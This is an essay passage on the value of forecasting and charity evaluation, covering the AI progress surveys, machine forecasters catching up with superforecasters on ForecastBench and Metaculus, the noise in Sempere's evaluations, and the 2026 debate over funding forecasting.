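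Whether a member's independent judgement benefits the community depends on what the other members do. Suppose five people each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the vote is right only 70% of the time. If one or two of the copiers start reporting their own views, this doesn't change, because the rest still vote together and form a majority. If three do, the vote is right about 78% of the time, and if all four do, about 84%. Independence therefore helps this group only when most of its members practise it. When all five judge independently, a member who acts on her own view rather than the majority's has a 70% chance of being right instead of 84%.

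In the same example, suppose one of the five has a superb public record and a 75% chance of being right. If the others defer to her, the group's accuracy falls from at least 84% to 75%, even though she is its best member. Deference helps when her advantage is larger, or when the others have no independent information.

The kind of question on which a forecaster earned her record also matters. One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that people make very questionable assumptions when they use calibration on past questions to decide whom to trust. Success in forecasting elections less than a year away may justify trusting her about the next election, but it gives much less reason to overrule specialists on the long-term effects of AI.

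Some people reported benefits to whole groups. One participant, who had worked in three offices, thought prediction markets had clearly changed the culture in two of them, affecting people's research and choice of projects. Another recalled that prominent media outlets had given Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning in 2016, and credited prediction markets with the more reasonable odds that outlets publish now. Both are personal impressions, and the media had an obvious reason to become more cautious after Clinton lost.

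Zhang questioned whether better public judgement would be good, and put the chance that general efforts to improve it are beneficial at about 60%. Zhang argued that altruistic people concerned about catastrophic risks are already unusually interested in forecasting, and might lose their advantage over others if the skill spread. This argument holds only if less altruistic people would use better forecasts to do harm. A commenter replied that the answer also depends on how much altruists need to coordinate with others to reduce these risks, and put the chance of a benefit at 80 to 90%.

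### The AI forecasting surveys

Lifland helped organise public surveys in 2025 and 2026 in which hundreds of people forecast AI progress over the coming year. He wanted to establish common knowledge of how fast AI was moving relative to people's expectations, and to find out who predicted it best. The surveys were not meant to inform important decisions directly, so they are an unusually clear attempt at the pathways in this section.

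They had some success with the first aim. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts of 421 people with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
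| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 or soon after, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. Lifland welcomed this as evidence against the common complaint that forecasters underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effects on the world.

Finding the best forecasters was harder. The blog Planned Obsolescence lists eleven questions in the 2025 survey, with five on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's risk categories, one on revenue and one on public concern. OpenAI dropped one of the risk categories, which left ten. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra finished third and Wildeford fourteenth. Lifland noticed people citing Ryan Greenblatt's second place and Cotra's third as a reason to listen to them, and thought these people might be reading too much into "so few questions".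 He paid attention to both forecasters, but almost entirely for other reasons.

The results also did not show which view of the future to trust. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. One explanation is that the two groups disagree less about how AI will score on benchmarks than about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They differ mainly on whether benchmarks are a good guide to real ability, and most of the survey's questions could not distinguish between their views.

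In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland wrote that he had stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method. He spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and guessed that others had spent 20 to 60 hours in total. He called the decision to run it again borderline.

### Machine forecasters

The search for talent assumes that good forecasters are scarce. By late 2026, AI systems had made good forecasts much less so.

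The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on two types of question. Dataset questions are about regularly updated figures, such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting platforms. In late 2025, FRI's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI systems would reach overall parity with superforecasters in November 2026. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, ahead of the projected date, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

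Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the comparison. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, but by July Cassi's system had overtaken them on those questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a complaint that is harder to answer. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it was comparing improving AI systems with an old human result. FRI acknowledged that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

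Another weakness of market questions is that entrants see the current market price and can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had beaten that price. As with the 1,000 guessers, some would pass by luck, about 26 of the 527 if the test wrongly passes one entrant in twenty. After correcting for this, Dominus found no entrant that had demonstrably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

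The Metaculus contests are a fairer comparison, because people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pro team beat the bot team by about 20 points per question. The lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26 in the summer, the statistical tie that Wilson reported. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. In Metaculus's summer cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

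A funder now has less reason to search for people who can answer ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander noted that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. But Sempere's pathway was about what good forecasters go on to do, and a high score could still be a sign of good judgement if the entrant earned it without copying. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. Anyone looking for talented people must now prevent entrants from submitting bots' forecasts as their own, which is difficult in an open online tournament.

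Human skill may remain scarce on the questions that machines handle badly. FRI tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. A year later, experts told Alexander they thought the machines still trailed the best superforecasters. Both humans and machines have struggled to forecast progress in AI. In summer 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year, and it did. Someone who could reliably do better would be very valuable, but with only a few questions a year, each slow to resolve, it would take a long time to tell her from someone lucky.

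## Evaluation, and the 2026 dispute over funding forecasting

The evaluation half of Sempere's post is harder to test than the forecasting half because evaluators rarely find out whether they were right. A forecaster eventually learns whether a bill passed, but nobody observes the true value of a research institute, so a Brier score can't measure an evaluator's accuracy in judging one.

A simple example supports Sempere's preference for prioritisation over execution. Suppose a grant produces 10 units of good. If the staff accept an evaluator's criticism and the project improves by a fifth, the gain is 2 units. If the evaluator instead persuades the funder to move the money to a project that produces 30, the gain is 20, whether or not the staff agree. But prioritisation requires a more demanding evaluation, because the funder needs to know that the new project is better than the old one. A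 charity can rewrite a weak training course without making any such comparison.

### Noise

An example shows why Sempere worried about noisy evaluations. Suppose projects of a certain kind are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and an evaluator's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10. She gives one project a score of 30. Real differences between projects account for only a fifth of the variation in her scores:

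5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2

If values and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate therefore lies only a fifth of the way from the average to the score:

10 + 0.2 × (30 − 10) = 14

A funder should prefer another project that he reliably knows to be worth 18. If he takes the score of 30 at face value and picks that project instead, he expects to gain 12 but loses 4 on average. The high-scoring project has only about a 19% chance of being worth more than 18. Its score is also unremarkable, since the best of 20 such projects would score about 31 on average.

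The evaluation still has some value. If the funder has only her scores for those 20 projects, he should pick the highest, because he can expect about 14 from it and only 10 from a project picked at random. His mistake would be to compare a noisy score with a reliable one, or to use the score to decide how much money to give.

### Paying for advice and taking it

Sempere worried less about indifference, because readers had responded warmly to some of his evaluations and funders seemed keen to pay for more. Linch Zhang replied in January 2022 that this wasn't much evidence. Funders might pay on the off chance that an evaluation proves useful, or to be known for funding evaluations, and might still be unwilling to change direction when the results arrive.

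Sempere's next published evaluation, *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (2021), fits Zhang's description fairly well. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid for it, and it came out less than three weeks after the post on pathways. A representative of the fund wrote on the forum that evaluations of this kind might be anything from very useful to too speculative to rely on, and that they were well worth trying.

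Sempere's earlier evaluations give a better idea of what funders got for their money. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), he did brief online searches on people and groups that an EA fund had supported at least two years before. Of 23 grants worth $803,650, he judged six more successful than expected, five as successful as expected, three disappointing and three unsuccessful. He found very little information about the remaining six, which had received 36% of the money.

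Even the successes were hard to value, such as a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Average views of his videos had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. But Sempere thought the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure.

Sempere kept the grant-by-grant assessments private, partly because a mistake could disproportionately harm the person it concerned. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, some of whom called them "at least somewhat useful". In the public comments, the director of the organisation that ran the fund encouraged more reviews, and another reply suggested paying $2,000 for any that proved popular on the forum, whatever its conclusions. Zhang distinguished this kind of enthusiasm from willingness to act. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the project,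 added that few of the results had surprised him and that regular readers of the forum could have guessed most of them. The evaluation gave funders who already expected those results no reason to move money.

*Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) followed eight days later and covered groups that try to improve the very long-term future. Sempere had hoped to estimate each group's impact in a common unit, however roughly. In his invented example, organisation A produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good for a given amount of resources, and organisation B produces between 0.01 and 1,000. The ranges overlap, but he would still choose A. Noise in the estimates matters less when the real differences are this large. If each range covers the middle 90% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the two estimates are independent, A is better about 85% of the time.

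In the end he produced no such estimates and no ranking, and warned readers not to use the evaluations as they stood for real decisions. He counted two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in the review of the fund's grants. An evaluation of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three.

The new evaluations had similar problems. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as nuclear war, had estimated a roughly 95% chance that extra money would do more good there than in AI safety. Sempere's version of its model gave roughly 50%. David Denkenberger of the Alliance then explained part of the calculation, and Sempere replied that he had probably misunderstood it, though the correction changed his estimates only slightly. He judged the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge, by skimming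 its researchers' past work, and classed about five of them as aligned with his priorities and about 14 as unaligned or unproductive. Readers of a draft called this "almost unfairly subjective", and someone who saw only the two numbers might mistake them for a measurement.

Michael Aird, who posts as MichaelA, asked what the evaluations were for. Sempere answered that he had mainly wanted to see whether such work was possible, learn about the organisations and show what QURI could do. He said he would be curious to hear if any largish donations changed as a result.

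His most direct attempt to judge a funder's priorities was *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022). Open Philanthropy had given $200 million to this cause between 2013 and 2021. Sempere estimated that these grants did less good than its grants to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, or the Against Malaria Foundation. His estimates each spanned two or three orders of magnitude but did not overlap, so he could rank the grants despite the uncertainty. One critic objected that the programme was trying to build a political movement, and that Sempere's measure, healthy years of life, would miss the movement's later benefits.

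Whoever was right, the review came too late to affect the programme. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* had announced the programme's independence in 2021, describing it as a natural progression and expressing the funder's hope that other donors would contribute. By then, Open Philanthropy had also concluded that its global health grants were considerably more cost-effective. Sempere complained that it could have realised this sooner. Before he published the review, an Open Philanthropy employee read a draft and, to Gooen's surprise, recommended publishing it. The reception was again good, but Gooen wrote that the analysis had hardly changed his opinion of Open Philanthropy.

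By the time he wrote *Measure is unceasing* (2023), Sempere was less confident about demand. He wrote that his work on estimating impact seemed "much less valuable than it could have been". The Future Fund, which had used some of QURI's tools, no longer existed, and Open Philanthropy didn't seem very interested in his attempts to "estimate everything". The loss of the Future Fund was bad luck, but Open Philanthropy's lack of interest supports Zhang's view.

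In reply to Eevee's (2023) forum post *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Larks said that publishing yearly reviews of AI safety organisations had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work", and that it was never clear how many people the reviews helped. *Impact Evaluation in EA*, which draws on conversations with organisations, suggests that some have strong views about their work and expect any evidence from an evaluation to be too weak to change those views.

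That expectation may be reasonable. In the example above, a funder who correctly cuts the score of 30 to 14 will leave his money in the project worth 18, and an observer might think he had ignored the evaluator. Sempere's worry and Zhang's are therefore hard to address at the same time. If evaluations are very noisy, people who use them properly will seldom change their decisions, and many of those who do will be trusting the evaluations too much.

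### The case against funding forecasting

In 2026 forecasters had to defend the value of their field after Marcus Abramovitch, the former number one on Manifold, published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, which he had kept in his drafts for three years. He argued that supporters of forecasting, like supporters of blockchain, had fallen in love with a tool and gone looking for problems, when people should start with a problem and then look for a tool.

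He estimated that EA had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. He compared this with the results he could point to in other causes, such as the hundreds of millions of hens now living outside cages and the roughly 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. He saw very few cases in which a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision.

Funders sometimes defend such spending as hits-based giving, which means backing many long shots in the hope that a few succeed enormously. Abramovitch replied that this is also a reason to stop backing the ones that don't. He attributed the continued funding to culture. He thought forecasting felt more useful than it was because it is an enjoyable game that lets people be right when others are wrong.

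The comparison with blockchain is the weakest part of his case. One LessWrong reader agreed that starting from a tool almost never works, but pointed out that a half-developed tool can save years when a suitable problem appears. Other commenters already had questions they wanted answered. His argument about results is much stronger. Most of the replies concerned what the money had bought, what to compare it with and how long to wait.

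### What the money bought

The $100 million was a rough figure, because Abramovitch had taken some totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets but had not yet added up every grant and investment. A staff member at the Swift Centre said it had never received the "millions" that the post attributed to it, and Abramovitch promised a correction. Another commenter guessed that forecasting received about $10 million a year from money meant for AI and the long-term future, even counting projects like METR and *AI 2027*. But a third said that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund alone had granted $15.9 million in 2025. At that rate, $100 million would be a little over six years' spending, so Abramovitch's estimate is plausible.

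Both the total and the achievements depend on what counts as forecasting. Some defenders cited *AI 2027* as a success. Abramovitch also counted it as forecasting, though he hadn't meant to argue against it in the post. Anyone who counts its influence as a benefit should also count its budget as a cost. Lifland agreed in the LessWrong discussion that the record of tournament-style forecasting so far "isn't great".

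Several defenders agreed that funders had chosen badly. The Swift Centre staff member thought most of the money had gone to platforms and research when it should have gone into helping people make decisions. He would have spent a few hundred thousand dollars keeping sites like Metaculus running. A colleague would have preferred small, unusual projects that tried new ways of making decisions. Abramovitch had himself argued that if forecasting worked well, funders would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions.

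If they are right, $100 million of disappointing grants is weak evidence about the next grant to a team that advises a minister, though it is better evidence against funding another platform. The large prediction markets have raised billions of dollars from investors, so a charitable grant adds little to what they would do anyway.

The grant investigator at Founders Pledge separated four things that funders might be buying: more accurate methods, wider use of forecasting, forecasting teams inside influential institutions, and forecasts that anyone can use. He thought the habits behind forecasts might matter more than the forecasts themselves, so he saw the best case for forecasting in changing how institutions reason. If he is right, that would explain why so few individual forecasts have visibly changed decisions. But accuracy scores would then be a poor measure of success, and funders would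 need to compare forecasting with other ways of teaching people to reason carefully.

### Comparison and time

Rosenberg objected to the comparison with hens and malaria. He thought FRI was more like a think tank or a publisher of public data such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to trace. Philanthropists and governments were spending billions of dollars on AI policy, and he thought it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust.

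The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that forecasting is worth funding. Rosenberg admitted that most evaluations of think tanks had disappointed him, so a funder who uses his comparison has no reliable standard to hold FRI to. One critic in the EA Forum discussion added that Rosenberg's defence rested mostly on arguments about AI, so FRI should compete with other AI safety work for funding. Rosenberg broadly agreed, since most of FRI's funding had gone to AI projects.

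The same critic said that organisations receiving money should have to show results, and Rosenberg agreed with that too. Because much of the work was confidential, FRI had mainly shown its case studies to its funders and let them judge. It also had targets for citations in prominent places. Citations can show that people noticed the research, but not that it changed their decisions. The funders can see more, though they have an interest in believing that their earlier grants were wise. Abramovitch similarly said that people who forecast for a living should assume they overrate forecasting.

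Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for forecasting social science results, suggested pooling the confidential cases and making rough estimates. She was confident that defenders could name organisations with combined budgets of over $100 billion a year that were interested in forecasts, although she expected most of them to do nothing substantive. The benefit would then depend on the share of spending that forecasts inform and on how much they improve it. If both figures were 1%, the gain would be

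$100 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 = $10 million a year

If both were 0.1%, it would be only $100,000. Abramovitch distrusted calculations that multiply a large number by a small percentage, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Vivalt answered that an organisation could track the share of spending. The size of the improvement is harder to observe, but a randomised trial like the one she was planning might help to measure it.

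Others thought Abramovitch was impatient. FRI had existed for little more than three years, and Rosenberg described targeted efforts to help decision-makers as mostly recent. The Founders Pledge investigator also said not enough time had passed to judge. This is a reasonable defence of FRI, but it is less convincing for forecasting in government, where people had been trying since at least 1964 and the classified market ran for about a decade.

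How much the lack of visible results should count against forecasting depends on how likely a success would be to show. Suppose a funder starts out 20% confident that forecasting will pay off enormously. If a success on that scale would have become publicly obvious by now half the time, and it hasn't, her confidence should fall to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

If most of the benefits are secret or still to come, so that a success would have had a 10% chance of becoming obvious by now, her confidence should fall only to about 18%. Abramovitch and Rosenberg could therefore agree on every public fact and still disagree about how much to fund.

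### The Forecasting Fund closes

Coefficient Giving had decided to close its Forecasting Fund before Abramovitch's post appeared, so the post can't have been the cause. In its *Request for Proposals*, the funder had offered $8–10 million for AI systems that would improve forecasting and reasoning, with a deadline of 6 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the fund. It would still consider the proposals, but expected to support fewer than planned. The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving gave no reason on the fund's page, and said it was still making "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including its AI fund.

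The funder already shared some of the critics' concerns when it wrote the request for proposals. It wanted forecasts that would guide action, and noted that a candidate's chance of winning an election could rise from 45% to 60% without clear policy implications for most people. It also wrote that a record of accuracy often doesn't convince decision-makers. These concerns may have contributed to the closure, but the funder may equally have decided that most of the forecasting worth paying for was about AI and belonged with its other AI grants.

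One commenter on Abramovitch's post expected the change to make forecasting grants more useful, because staff would presumably judge them by the same criteria as the other grants in each fund. That would be prioritisation in Sempere's sense. Abramovitch welcomed the end of the fund, but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

Some funding for forecasting remained available. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice posted on 19 March by a University of Washington research centre, lists forecasting among the subjects for which Coefficient Giving would fund courses, fellowships and events. EA Funds announced that it was replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, whose early grants Sempere had reviewed, with a Transformative AI Fund that would also support forecasting.

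In April, Sempere told readers of his newsletter that a grant related to it would not be renewed, and that he felt "a bit more free to speak now" about Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants. Evaluators who depend on a funder have a reason to judge it leniently. Averaging the opinions of many evaluators with the same funder would reduce random errors but would not remove that bias.
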